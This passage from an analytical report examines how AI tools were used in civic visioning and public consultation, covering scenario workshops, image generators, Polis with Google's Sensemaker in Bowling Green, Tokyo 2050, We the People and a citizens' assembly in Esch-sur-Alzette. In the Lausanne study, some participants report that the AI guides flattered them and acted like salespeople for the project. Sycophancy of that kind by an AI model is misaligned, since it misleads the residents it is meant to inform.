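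*The Time Machine* (Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the scenarios themselves. It found that, with suitable prompts, more than 70% of AI-generated scenarios could start a discussion and more than half contained new ideas. Starting a discussion is a low bar, since a bad scenario can do it too. The figures would be more informative alongside the same figures for scenarios written by people.

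Thoring, Klöckner and Larsen tried ChatGPT in the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives its judgements over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. They had ChatGPT rate and revise scenarios, and also act as a "clone" of a particular expert. They concluded that AI could add new perspectives to a panel but could not replace individual experts. A council that used a model to represent absent teenagers would probably have at least as much difficulty, because teenagers publish fewer opinions than experts for a model to imitate.

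### Making proposals more specific

People's first suggestions are often too vague to serve as steps in a plan. In *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026) tested whether AI could help. In a structured democratic dialogue, participants answer one question, explain their answers, take questions from the others, and then work out together how the ideas influence each other. The study's dialogue took place online in autumn 2023. Eighteen people, including AI developers and specialists in ethics and human rights, proposed 64 ways to protect humanity from the harms of AI.

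Twelve of the participants agreed to try the assistant. It sent each person's first proposal to GPT-4 with an instruction to make it more specific, measurable, assignable (clear about who should act) and relevant. The participants could use, change or ignore the result, and they rated it afterwards.

According to the abstract, most participants approved of the changes and about a third remained sceptical. The detailed ratings are more mixed. Seven of the twelve thought the AI had improved their explanation by "a lot" or more, and five thought it had helped only somewhat or not at all. Eleven were satisfied with how measurable it made their proposals, and eleven with how assignable. But half said it had not made their proposals more specific, which was the first thing the researchers had asked it to do.

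These are twelve experts' opinions of changes to their own work. No outsiders compared the versions blind, and no participants got help from a person instead of the model. In some cases the model dropped a participant's original text, and the participant had to put it back. Laouris and colleagues blame their prompt, which didn't tell the model to keep the original. They suggest that a future assistant should ask questions, such as who would carry out the proposal. Maier and colleagues' experiment with car features supports this idea, because people did more of the thinking when AI asked them questions than when it rewrote their ideas.

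A vision can also become specific too early. The assistant might turn the father's wish for his children to be able to stay in Ferrisford into "By 2035 the housing department will build 80 affordable homes." That goal is measurable and assignable, but it puts houses ahead of jobs or a better school. The assistant would be more useful later, when residents have agreed on a future and are working back from it. The line about the 2030 ferry trial, for example, still needs to include who will hire the boat.

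### Pictures of a future street

Image generators let a group see a future within minutes, without an illustrator. In *WeDesign*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) tried one, Stable Diffusion XL, with 14 Montréal residents, including wheelchair users and older people. The residents worked in five groups, each with an AI specialist and an architect or planner. Over about three hours, the groups wrote about 440 prompts for parks, streets and squares, and the generator made four images for each.

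Participants found this livelier than an ordinary consultation. Accidents sometimes helped, as when one group decided to keep a wooden bench that the generator had added to a picture without being asked. But the generator was bad at what many participants cared about most. When one group asked for wheelchair-friendly benches, it scattered wheelchairs around the scene. It seldom changed the slope of a ramp or left room beside a bench. It also drew vaguely European streets when people asked for their own neighbourhoods. French speakers switched to English because English prompts worked better.

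The image generator is now old, and newer ones follow instructions more closely. The study had no comparison group that worked with pencils or a human illustrator, so we can't tell how much of the liveliness came from AI. Mushkani and colleagues also interviewed six planning professionals, one of whom worried that an endless supply of images would raise people's expectations too high. That could happen in Ferrisford if residents saw a polished picture of the riverside without its cost.

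In a newer study, *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026) followed people's ideas from one picture to the next. They recorded 31 visitors to a Japanese science museum, in eight groups, imagining future cities with digital signs. The exercise took half an hour. After each round of discussion, a facilitator wrote a prompt, mostly for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and the group discussed the new picture.

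In one group, several people wanted signs to help in disasters, for example by giving news of missing people or showing where to evacuate. The facilitator put disaster uses in the prompt, but the generated picture mainly showed signs built into roads, which had been one person's idea. The group then talked about lanes and traffic. Another participant asked where the park had gone and is not heard again in the recording. Nobody had decided to drop the disaster signs or the park.

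Pictures helped another group change its mind. Its members had suggested putting displays on bridges, guardrails and road surfaces. When they saw all of these in one picture, they found the city artificial and exhausting and didn't want to live there. One member proposed that physical signs should eventually disappear from the city. A written list probably wouldn't have had the same effect. Ferrisford could use pictures before it adopts a vision, to find out whether people still like their proposals when they see them together.

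The generator also added things that nobody had proposed, including drones and see-through displays. One facilitator said it tended to put drones into future scenes on its own. The displays gave someone the idea of showing information without spoiling the view. But the exercise was about digital technology from the start, so it provides little evidence of whether the generator would add gadgets to a picture of an ordinary river town.

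Kubota and colleagues can't show that the pictures caused the disaster signs to fade, because no group worked without pictures and people drop ideas in ordinary conversation too. The researchers also ran the groups, wrote the prompts and chose which images to show. They report that the lead author suspected during the workshop that pictures would narrow the discussion, and they describe how the author looked for counterexamples.

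### AI guides to a planned street

Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, ran a larger online experiment with 200 people. They built a digital model of central Lausanne from a drone scan and added a street redesign with bike lanes, trees and fewer parking spaces. About half the participants watched 360-degree videos in which a narrator led them along the street. The others got the same facts as text and still images. Everyone could then talk to two AI guides. Flo answered factual questions, and Gustavo asked people what they thought and pointed out trade-offs.

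People who had watched the videos wrote more when asked what they remembered (22 words on average, against 16). They were also more likely to name somebody who would benefit from the new street when they talked to Gustavo (63% against 44%). Both groups had the AI guides, so these differences are effects of the videos, and the experiment can't show what effect the guides had. The vote can't show this either, since at least 95% of each group approved the plan.

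The guides were most useful for revealing what the information left out. The researchers had modelled it on official consultation material, which gave neither the cost nor the timetable, and 36% of participants asked Flo about the cost. A council could run such a test before a consultation and add the missing information, so that even people who would never ask receive it.

About 60% of participants rated the guides moderately or very helpful. But some thought the guides acted like a "salesperson" for the project, and eight complained without prompting that the guides flattered them or agreed too readily. Both guides relied on information the researchers had taken from the city's own planning documents, so a critic of the redesign would have had reason to be wary.

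Most of the participants' comments on the plan were friendly, whereas newspaper readers in Lausanne had been hostile to the real project. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that the design of online comment sections explains part of the difference. A simpler explanation is that the participants, most of whom lived in Britain, would not lose any parking. The researchers list this lack of a real stake as the study's most important limitation.

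The participants were also judging a finished design, which comes much later than a vision. If Ferrisford could afford a digital model of only one version of the riverside, that version would probably seem more real than the others, and residents might remember it better for that reason alone. Showing residents rough sketches of three versions would be fairer.

### More futures or ready-made ones

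Whether a model widens the range of futures people consider depends partly on what they ask it to do. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, found that innovation managers used ChatGPT in three ways. Some handed over the whole task to explore something new, some had it expand on what they already believed, and some went back and forth between its suggestions and their own thinking. A council that already favours housing could easily end up using it in the second way. It would get four detailed futures, all with homes on the riverside, and might mistake the detail for variety.

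These workshops neither confirm nor refute Chwalisz and colleagues' fear that ready-made futures displace people's own. They also can't show whether the sameness that researchers found in metaphors and product ideas extends to visions. In Japan, the see-through displays opened up one discussion, while another discussion lost its disaster signs, and the researchers didn't measure which kind of change was more common. The studies in Borås and Montréal relied largely on what participants said about the experience, and people can honestly report that a scenario gave them new perspectives without knowing which futures they would have thought of on their own.

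A fairly simple experiment would help. Researchers could ask forty groups of residents to write down futures for the same town, then have half the groups continue with a model and the other half without one. Judges who didn't know which groups had used AI could count the distinct futures and rate how plausible, consistent and challenging they were. A few weeks later, the researchers could ask everyone to describe the futures they remembered, to see whether people in the AI groups recalled their own ideas or the model's.

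Until someone does this, a council can at least keep ideas from dropping out unnoticed. Kubota and colleagues recommend tools and facilitation that show a group which concerns have disappeared from its discussion. Ferrisford could pin up the futures that residents wrote down before they saw the model's, and compare them with each new story or picture. If residents had included the ferry but a new picture left it out, the group could ask for another picture or openly decide to omit the ferry.

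## Bowling Green, Kentucky: a 25-year plan made with AI summaries

Bowling Green, Kentucky, has used AI while writing a real vision, and far more people took part than in any of these workshops. The city has about 76,000 residents. It is the seat of Warren County, which had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and may have 233,000 by 2050. In 2023, Doug Gorman became the county's judge executive, the elected head of its government. He often said that growth could happen either to the community or for it.

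### From a workshop to a plan

The work began in summer 2023 with a one-day workshop on what the area would be like after doubling in size. More than 40 local leaders attended, according to the resulting plan, BG 2050 Initiative's *This is how we build the BG we believe in* (2026). Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* puts the number at 30. Participants used a method called civic imagination, in which people picture a future they want before discussing how to reach it.

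During 2024 a local consultancy, InnoEngine, expanded this to about 100 volunteers in eight working groups: economic development, housing, infrastructure, public health, quality of life, storytelling, talent development and tourism. They had therefore started imagining the future before they saw any AI summary, which makes it less likely that a model's ideas displaced their own.

Woodruff and Carlson report in *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people* that Jigsaw, a technology incubator inside Google, then contacted Gorman about Sensemaker, its new tool for analysing large numbers of comments. Google also provided funding, Darshana Narayanan writes in Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here's What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice*. Narayanan managed the project on the ground for the non-profit that runs Polis, the software the county used to collect residents' ideas.

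From 14 February to 17 March 2025, people could use a website to submit ideas for the area's next 25 years and vote on other people's ideas. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the results, reports 1,034,868 responses from 7,890 residents. Residents submitted 3,940 ideas, which Sensemaker sorted into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

The working groups studied the results during 2025 and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine combined these into a strategic plan, which went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The county's planners are now basing a land-use plan on it. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* reports that the online conversation has also inspired a national project.

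### How Polis finds agreement

On Polis, people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but can't reply to them. In TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, describes a resident who proposed a law requiring restaurants to put ketchup sachets in takeaway bags. Anyone who preferred mustard could vote against this and propose mustard, but couldn't start an argument.

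This design prevents a lot of abuse, but it also prevents people from giving each other reasons. The online conversation was therefore broad listening, not deliberation. Any deliberation took place in the working groups, among about 100 people.

Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. As *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains, the software then uses two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which people's votes differ most and places everyone on a flat map, so that people who vote alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. The software uses only the votes, not information such as a person's occupation or political party.

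The groups make it possible to distinguish an idea that people on all sides like from one that is popular with a large majority group. Polis does this with a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, take the number of people who agreed with the statement (*A*) and the number who voted on it, including passes (*N*). With two groups, the score is:

Score = (*A*₁ + 1)/(*N*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*N*₂ + 2)

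Each additional group adds another fraction to the product. The extra 1 and 2 prevent a statement from getting a perfect score from only a few votes. If only two people in a group have voted and both agreed, the group's fraction is 3/4 instead of 1.

Suppose Ferrisford uses Polis, and the software finds one group of 98 people and another of 48. Everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
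|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The last bus should leave at midnight." | 79 of 98 | 39 of 48 | 118 of 146 (81%) | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |
| "Build 400 homes on the mill site." | 97 of 98 | 21 of 48 | 118 of 146 (81%) | 0.98 × 0.44 = 0.43 |

An ordinary count would rank these equally. The score puts the bus first, because most of the smaller group doesn't want the homes.

The best-known result from Bowling Green is that more than half the ideas won agreement from at least 80% of those who voted on them. Many reports took this as a sign that residents were less divided than they seemed. But the figure alone can't show how much of the agreement crossed group lines, because both Ferrisford statements would also pass the 80% test.

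Residents could also vote for new housing, untouched farmland and better roads without having to choose between them or pay for them. The *Community Preferences Analysis* (2026), which planning staff and InnoEngine later made from the results, found that people broadly supported bike lanes and trails, but support was more mixed when a project required major tax increases or took space from cars.

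Some of the agreement rests on few votes. Each idea received about 260 responses on average, but the five unanimous ideas in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) had between 28 and 58 votes for or against. The idea with 28 votes was to expand a district of locally owned businesses. The voters weren't randomly chosen, and even in a random sample of 28, everyone would support the idea about one time in twenty if a tenth of residents opposed it.

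The table of votes was also mostly empty. Participants responded to an average of about 131 ideas each, roughly 3% of the total. This is enough to find broad patterns, but the software had to place each person on the map using votes on a small set of ideas that differed from person to person.

To go beyond simple popularity, the *Community Preferences Analysis* uses a Consensus Index, which measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across groups of respondents. The index sorts ideas into those that people across the groups like, those they dislike and those that divide them. This is a better basis for a plan than the 80% figure, but the analysis describes the index only in words and gives no formula, so a resident whose idea was classed as divisive can't check the calculation.

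### What Sensemaker wrote and what people wrote

Sensemaker started work after the voting closed. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes the process:

1. Gemini, Google's language model, reads the statements and proposes topics and subtopics.
2. It assigns each statement to one or more of them.
3. For each subtopic, it describes up to five themes, using the text of the statements but not the votes.
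4. The software uses the votes to pick the statements with the clearest agreement and disagreement, leaving out any with fewer than 20 votes. Gemini summarises these and cites the statements it used.
5. Gemini combines the summaries into an overview.

When Jigsaw repeated the sorting, the tool assigned statements to the same topics about 90% of the time. At that rate, a second run would assign around 390 of Bowling Green's ideas to different topics. Most would probably go to a related topic, but a working group that read only its own topics could miss some.

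Early tests produced worse errors. Green recalls that the model turned a single post against sweet treats in kindergarten into a general wish of the people of Bowling Green. Jigsaw responded with human reviews, a small private trial in the city and the citations, which let readers check each claim against residents' own words. Citations protect well against invented claims, but they don't help readers notice omissions, such as the minority views that AI summaries tend to lose.

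The overview of the Bowling Green report shows how a summary can understate a conflict. Its paragraph on equity and inclusion describes a conversation about a welcoming community, support for immigrants and refugees, and cultural diversity. Narayanan, who saw the same votes, reports sharp disagreements about immigration, LGBTQ rights and "who the town was for". The report's detailed pages did mark areas of mixed opinion. But in the process Jigsaw documents, the overview doesn't draw on the sections about agreement and disagreement, so someone who read only the overview could easily miss the dispute.

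The same process casts doubt on the overview's report of "strong support" for more arts and culture. Many residents did propose new venues, and the votes may well have supported them, but if Gemini wrote that sentence from the themes, it reflects what people proposed and not how others voted.

Gemini's writing was limited to this report. People were responsible for the documents before and after it:

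| Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| The 3,940 ideas | Participants |
| Topic names and summaries in the 2025 report | Gemini, through Sensemaker |
| Recommendations from the eight groups | Volunteers who had read the public's ideas |
| The strategic plan of April 2026 | InnoEngine, guided by a committee of local officials and the chamber of commerce |
| The *Community Preferences Analysis* | Planning staff and InnoEngine |

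BG 2050 Initiative doesn't mention using AI to draft the plan itself. A resident who dislikes a sentence in the plan can complain to InnoEngine or Gorman, whose email addresses are at the end. This keeps people accountable for the vision, although the consultants had a lot of influence over its wording.

Moderators also shaped the material before it reached Gemini. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reported during the campaign that people had submitted about 5,500 statements by 7 March, and that moderators had cut these to nearly 3,500, mainly to remove repeats. Removing repeats saves voters time, but moderators have to judge whether similar statements, such as "more buses" and "later buses", express the same idea.

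Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that local leaders estimate Sensemaker saved them 28 days on average. Jigsaw put the cost of processing about 1,000 statements at less than a dollar in April 2025. It is unknown whether the report was as good as one written by people, because nobody wrote one for comparison. Two planners could have summarised five of the 70 subtopics by hand before reading the AI's version, then looked for ideas that appeared in only one of the versions.

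### Who took part

Nobody knows how well the participants represented the county, because the website didn't collect demographic information. Narayanan told Horowitz that this made it difficult to determine who was missing. Gorman liked being able to judge ideas without knowing their authors' party, but a few optional questions about age, neighbourhood and housing would have kept the ideas anonymous and shown whether renters or teenagers had taken part.

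The 7,890 participants equal about 5% of the county's population. Google and several news reports compare the turnout to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, but the conversation covered the whole county. Anyone who worked or spent time in the county was also invited, so some participants may have lived elsewhere.

Comparisons with ordinary meetings vary even more. Green calls the conversation a thousand times larger than a normal town hall, which assumes that eight people attend one. In County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*, Gorman puts attendance at the county's usual meetings and hearings at fewer than 200, which would make the conversation about forty times larger. Even that is a big increase, though tapping a phone a few times takes much less effort than spending an evening at a public meeting.

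The organisers worked hard to reach people who seldom attend public meetings. Before the launch, Jigsaw's researchers spent time with residents on the margins of local politics. They took one student to a planning meeting after he said he couldn't go because he wasn't a lawyer. The campaign then translated its materials into nine languages. Volunteers carried iPads to soup kitchens, rural diners and flea markets, and spoke to Afghan Uber drivers, people queuing at the vehicle licensing office and worshippers at churches and the Islamic Center. They also delivered a mock newspaper dated 2050.

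This effort probably brought people into the conversation who would never have come to a hearing. Laura Torres, a mother who had recently moved into a Habitat for Humanity home, told Woodruff and Carlson that people could respond before work or on a lunch break. The other three residents in their report are weaker evidence about the wider public, because the plan lists all three as working group members. The outreach also doesn't establish how many people from each group responded, and elsewhere, speakers at planning meetings were unrepresentative even when the meetings were held online.

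It's also hard to credit AI with the turnout. Sensemaker analysed the ideas after people had submitted them, and Polis can collect and count votes without a language model. The outreach probably brought in most participants. AI may have helped indirectly, because Gorman could promise that somebody would make sense of thousands of comments, and people are more likely to write if they expect an answer.

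Researchers can't separate these causes by studying only one conversation. Bowling Green still shows that thousands of people in a mid-sized American county will contribute to a 25-year vision, and that officials can process their ideas in weeks. To learn what AI added, researchers would need to compare several similar towns with the same outreach and voting, half using AI summaries and half paying people to write them.

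### Who gave the 83% approval

The most quoted sign of public approval comes from the company that supplied the AI. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that 83% of "local residents surveyed" believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. Despite that wording, this probably wasn't a county-wide poll. Jigsaw describes a survey of participants and local leaders after the conversation, and Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* attributes the 83% to participants.

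None of the three accounts gives the number of people who answered or explains how the organisers chose them. The accounts also differ about what people were judging. In Apolitical's version, participants expected the "exercise" as a whole to improve the plan. Someone could easily think that about a consultation with 8,000 people without having any opinion of the AI summary.

The figure therefore suggests only that many participants who answered were hopeful. People who gave up on the website after two minutes were probably less likely to fill in a survey about it. Respondents also could not have been approving the plan, which came out a year later. Green mentions similar results, of more than 80%, on whether people felt their voice mattered and whether they understood others better. These answers also need support from other evidence, because Parisi and colleagues found an "illusion of inclusion".

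The figures for local leaders have the same problem. According to Jigsaw, 90% of the leaders surveyed said they better understood what the community wanted. Many of them had presumably spent months on the project, and a summary can make a leader feel better informed even if it leaves something out. A more useful survey would ask a random sample of residents, including people who had never heard of the website, whether the finished plan reflects what they want.

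### What reached the plan

The strategic plan has nine initiatives: a shared story for the region, attracting new kinds of talent, support for start-ups, lifelong learning, career pathways, land use and infrastructure, quality of life, wellness, and planning in five-year steps. Comparing these with the priorities in the *Community Preferences Analysis* gives a rough idea of how much residents influenced the plan.

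| What residents broadly supported | What the plan offers |
|---|---|
| Sidewalks, safer crossings and connected walking routes | Connected greenways and more travel without a car, in a passage about getting to work |
| Sewers, drainage and other utilities before or alongside new building | A "complete community" planning model, with no mention of sewers, drainage or flooding |
| Protection of farmland and green space | A study of a land trust, new zoning and boundaries for urban services |
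| More varied and affordable housing | More types of housing, to follow from talks, studies and partnerships |
| Better-paid jobs and clearer routes into them | Separate initiatives on talent and career pathways |
| Passenger rail, especially to Nashville | Nothing |

The plan matches the analysis well on jobs, housing and farmland, but poorly on walking and on building infrastructure first. According to the analysis, walkability is one of the clearest priorities in the dataset, yet the plan never mentions sidewalks. The plan combines land use, transport, infrastructure and housing in one initiative, but has separate initiatives for the region's story, its talent and its start-ups.

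The membership of the working groups may explain some of this. The plan lists nearly every member with an employer or organisation, and only three simply as a "local resident". People who run businesses, schools and tourist attractions are likely to care about recruitment and visitors, and the plan's proposals include a larger convention centre, an indoor sports complex and a place on the Kentucky Bourbon Trail. Some of these may also have come from the public, but unlike Sensemaker's report, the plan doesn't link its proposals to residents' statements.

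A more charitable explanation is that a strategic plan has to give many organisations something to do, and rules about sewers and sidewalks fit better in a land-use plan. The *Community Preferences Analysis* was written for the land-use plan, and its latest version is dated only three weeks before the strategic plan. The analysis used the groups' discussions as well as the votes, so it isn't a pure record of what the public wanted.

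Even a good match wouldn't prove that residents changed anything. The riverfront is the example officials mention most. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping it was positive, and the county used the result to approach the federal government about funding. But the county had already held many planning sessions on the riverfront, and residents' feedback mainly strengthened the case for redevelopment. This comes close to the after-the-fact justification that Revel and Pénigaud warn against, although it is reasonable for officials to check that the public likes a project before spending more on it. An outdoor amphitheatre is a more likely example of residents' influence, because County News reports that the county is exploring one as a result of the feedback.

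The plan mostly leaves out the most divisive subjects. Horowitz listed a local Fairness Ordinance, which would ban discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity, among the common topics on the website. The plan includes a promise to be welcoming and inclusive but doesn't mention the ordinance. Leaving out such a dispute makes a vision easier to agree on, but residents on either side can't tell from it what "inclusive" will mean when the city has to vote.

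On one subject, the results went against the interests of the company that supplied the tool. Residents gave only mild support to promoting Bowling Green as a "tech hub" and tended to dislike the idea of branding it an "AI capital". The plan adopts neither label, though it proposes shared labs with AI equipment and training in AI skills. This is some evidence against crude influence by the developer, but it is limited because Gemini had no part in the votes. Any bias would more likely show in how Gemini named topics or chose themes. The county could easily test for that, since Sensemaker also works with models from other companies, such as Claude and Llama. If a different model produced quite different themes from the same 3,940 ideas, planners would know which parts of the report to treat with caution.

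The land-use plan will be a stricter test of residents' influence, because it will guide zoning and public investment. In its *Summer 2026 Newsletter*, the Warren County Planning Commission announced face-to-face meetings and online surveys on draft goals from August until the end of the year. It expects to finish the plan by the end of 2027. Residents who voted for infrastructure before growth can then check whether the plan includes a rule making developers wait until the sewers are ready.

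## Tokyo 2050 and other public deployments

Bowling Green used AI to plan for one county. Other organisers have used it to collect people's hopes in Tokyo, in every US congressional district, and among residents who don't all speak the same language. In one project, AI agents deliberated on people's behalf while those people did other things.

### Tokyo's 27,915 opinions

In late 2024, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government asked the public to imagine the city in the 2050s, and it used the answers in its long-term *Tokyo 2050 Strategy*, published in March 2025. The strategy describes a desirable future in each of 28 policy fields and sets out policies through 2035. In the foreword, Governor Koike Yuriko calls it "replete with the ideas presented by our residents".

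People could send in their ideas through an official website. According to the Japanese technology writer nishio, in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, the government had 11,622 opinions at an interim count and kept the call open until 20 December. Takahiro Yasuno, an AI engineer who had stood against Koike in that year's election for governor, advised on the analysis. The main tool was Talk to the City, free software that turns a pile of comments into a map:

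1. A language model splits each comment into separate points. The 11,622 opinions yielded 12,102 points.
2. The software turns each point into an embedding and plots it as a dot on the map.
3. It divides the dots into groups.
4. A language model reads points from each group and writes a label and a summary.

Unlike Polis, this method doesn't use votes. The map shows what people chose to write about, but not how many others agree with them. "More tourists" and "fewer tourists" could appear side by side, because both are about tourism.

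The exercise most clearly affected the strategy's list of policy fields. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, a guide to how officials used the opinions, shows that they split "safety and security" into four fields, including disaster preparedness and medical care, and added a field for young people. Tourism, previously part of culture and entertainment, got its own field after many people wrote about it, nishio reports. A policy field brings together plans and targets, so the change is real, although planners could have thought of most of these divisions without AI.

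Tracing a particular policy to the public's ideas is much harder. The guide prints AI summaries of opinions next to the titles of related policies, but a match doesn't show that the opinions led to the policy. For example, a summary of requests to put the city's power lines underground appears next to a policy for a Tokyo without utility poles. But the strategy lists the removal of poles from main roads in central Tokyo among the government's past achievements, so that policy was under way before anyone wrote in.

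Some of the summaries are poorly matched to policies. One reports worries that the surge in foreign visitors is crowding residents out, along with calls to change what visitors pay. The policies listed beside it include the further growth of tourism, more night-time tourism and making Tokyo the world's best city for food. Another summary describes a waterfront with luxury hotels, superyachts and Formula E races. It is so specific that it may come from very few people or a single company, but the guide doesn't give the number of opinions behind each summary.

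The strategy includes one page that is openly the work of generative AI. It makes 22 predictions for the next century, including teleportation, undersea homes and friendship with aliens. Nearly all of them depend on new technology, much like the answers Carichon and colleagues got from their models. This is unsurprising, because the government asked for a prediction of life in 100 years and the page is a lighthearted addition at the end of the document.

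The number of people who took part is unclear, since one person could send several opinions. Even if every opinion came from a different person, they would amount to about 0.2% of Tokyo's 14 million residents. The guide counts everyone who wrote in as a resident, wherever they lived, and leaves out subjects beyond the city's powers, such as the electoral system. It has no breakdown by age, but an earlier consultation suggests that older people may be underrepresented. In Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *都民意見大募集 「みんなでかなえる東京の未来！」 調査結果* (2019), people aged 70 or over made up less than 5% of 10,936 respondents, even though they could answer by post or fax.

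The government published its draft on 31 January 2025 and invited objections. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *意見募集結果* records 261 submissions in just over a month, containing 582 separate points. Officials replied to these, but on children and childcare they mostly cited policies already in the draft or promised to bear the comment in mind. The public therefore contributed most before there was a draft, and few people commented when they could have asked for changes to it.

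### Five people from each congressional district

We the People is a national project that grew out of Bowling Green's. The pollster Scott Rasmussen's Napolitan Institute ran it with Jigsaw, the Google incubator that had supplied Sensemaker. The organisers wanted to ask about the country's future, but the first conversation, which began in September 2025, was about what freedom and equality mean today.

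Its sampling was much better than Bowling Green's. In KET's *"What Could BG Be" Goes Nationwide*, Rasmussen explains that the organisers picked people at random and made the national sample representative by gender, age, race, party and education. 2,409 people took part, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. They answered open questions, and the AI followed up, for example by asking about the experiences behind their views. They then reacted to historic statements and to each other's answers. The Napolitan Institute (2025) counted 2,700 hours of participation and 1.6 million words. That is a little over an hour per person, longer than most surveys but much shorter than an assembly.

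AI models then synthesised the answers "with oversight", according to Power 107's *AI polling*, and participants voted on statements for a Declaration of American Ideals. Rasmussen writes in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) that a statement needed approval from the representatives of at least two-thirds of the districts. Twenty-seven statements passed.

The rule sounds stricter than it probably was. Suppose a district approved a statement if three of its five representatives did, and that 60% of people in every district liked the statement. By chance, about 68% of the groups of five would include at least three supporters, so the statement would pass in roughly 297 districts, and it needed only 290. The rule guards against statements that are popular only in some parts of the country, but five people are too few to show what a particular district thinks.

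Ground News' *AI polling* reports that most of the statements had over 80% agreement, and that no district opposed one based on Martin Luther King's hope that people would be judged by their character and not by the colour of their skin. Rasmussen concludes that most Americans share the country's founding ideals. They may well, but Americans on both sides of the argument over affirmative action quote King's line, so agreement on its wording doesn't resolve their dispute. The same is true of "inclusive" in Bowling Green's plan.

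In the organisers' survey, 94% of participants felt represented, and the share who felt that other Americans heard them rose from 40% to 68%, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* The survey had no comparison group, so reading strangers' answers for an hour without any AI might have had the same effect. The declaration has no official force, but the American Philosophical Society, a learned society in Philadelphia, agreed to display it.

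### A multilingual assembly in Luxembourg

Esch-sur-Alzette is Luxembourg's second-largest city, with 38,000 residents. Between March and June 2026 it held its first citizens' assembly, on how public spaces could strengthen community life. The assembly worked mainly in Luxembourgish, French and English, and also used Turkish, Arabic and Portuguese, according to *Do Multilingual Citizens’ Assemblies Work?* by DemocracyNext (DemNext), which helped design the process.

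The city invited 10,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over. Of these, 551 registered, and the organisers selected 40 to reflect the city's mix of age, gender, nationality, education, neighbourhood and length of residence (Anton and Thielen, 2026, *Recommendations & Final Report*). The selection could correct for some age groups registering less than others, but not for any difference in political interest between those who registered and those who didn't.

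During small-group discussions, a phone in the middle of each table ran Dembrane, which Chwalisz and colleagues cite as an example of AI that strengthens collaboration. The software transcribed the conversation without identifying speakers, and members could pause it to speak off the record. It then produced an analysis, which members and facilitators checked together and edited where it had misrepresented them. A facilitator who spoke no French could follow the French-speaking tables by reading a translation.

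Language remained a problem despite the software. DemNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) reports that the organisers first mixed languages at each table, with facilitators and members translating. This slowed the conversation, and some people hesitated to speak. After the first session, the organisers grouped tables by language instead. Professional interpreters still worked in the full meetings, and one member's husband interpreted for her from Turkish. DemNext thinks working in several languages made the assembly more representative than any single-language process could have been. This is plausible in a city like Esch, but nobody ran a single-language assembly for comparison. DemNext also had a stake in the result, and Dembrane's co-founder was in the room to keep the software running. The University of Luxembourg is responsible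 for an independent evaluation.

One session used backcasting, asking members to imagine a hot summer day in Esch in 2050 and then work backwards to what would have to change. Although people did the imagining, Anton and Thielen call the groups' pictures "strikingly similar", with more trees, shaded streets, open water and fewer cars. The members had spent the morning listening to climate experts and visiting an exhibition on the city's climate. Shared lectures can also make visions look alike, so when AI-assisted visions are similar, the AI may not be the cause.

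AI may have had more influence between sessions. Members produced 91 "guiding ideas", which the organisers sorted into four themes and condensed into 30 ideas for drafting. The facilitators used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process and structure documents and for "drafting support", and checked its output themselves. Anton and Thielen stress that the members' own cards and worksheets remained the main source. But although members had corrected the summary of their own table's discussion an hour after speaking, they were less able to notice what was lost when the 91 ideas became 30. Publishing both lists side by side would make omissions easier to see.

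People clearly controlled the last steps. Members drafted 80 proposed actions under 12 recommendations, and city officials judged 52 of them feasible as written and six not feasible. The members then revised the text and voted on each action by agreeing, recording a minor concern or making a serious objection. More than eight serious objections would remove an action. The organisers had set this limit at a fifth of 40 members, but only 28 people voted on the proposals about cars and cycling. If the limit stayed at eight, nearly a third of those voting would have had to object to remove one. None of those proposals had more than one objection, so the limit didn't affect the outcome.

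The members handed over their recommendations on 25 June, and the mayor promised to examine them carefully, according to the City of Esch's *Official presentation of the recommendations*. One recommendation is that the city report publicly on what it does with each of the others.

In winter 2025, a Finnish citizens' assembly on energy consumption used AI closer to the final wording, to help write a joint statement. *Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, lists the tasks tried: formulating questions for experts, and summarising, prioritising and editing arguments for the statement. Prioritising is the riskiest of these, because it means judging which arguments matter most. The researchers surveyed members and facilitators and observed the work, but their abstract doesn't give results. A pilot like this can show where people got stuck or overruled the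 AI. To find out whether AI changed the statement, researchers would need a comparison group without it, as in the later Finnish experiment with students.

### Agents that deliberate for their users

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. The site takes its voting method from the Habermas Machine but doesn't require people to be present. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions by May 2026.

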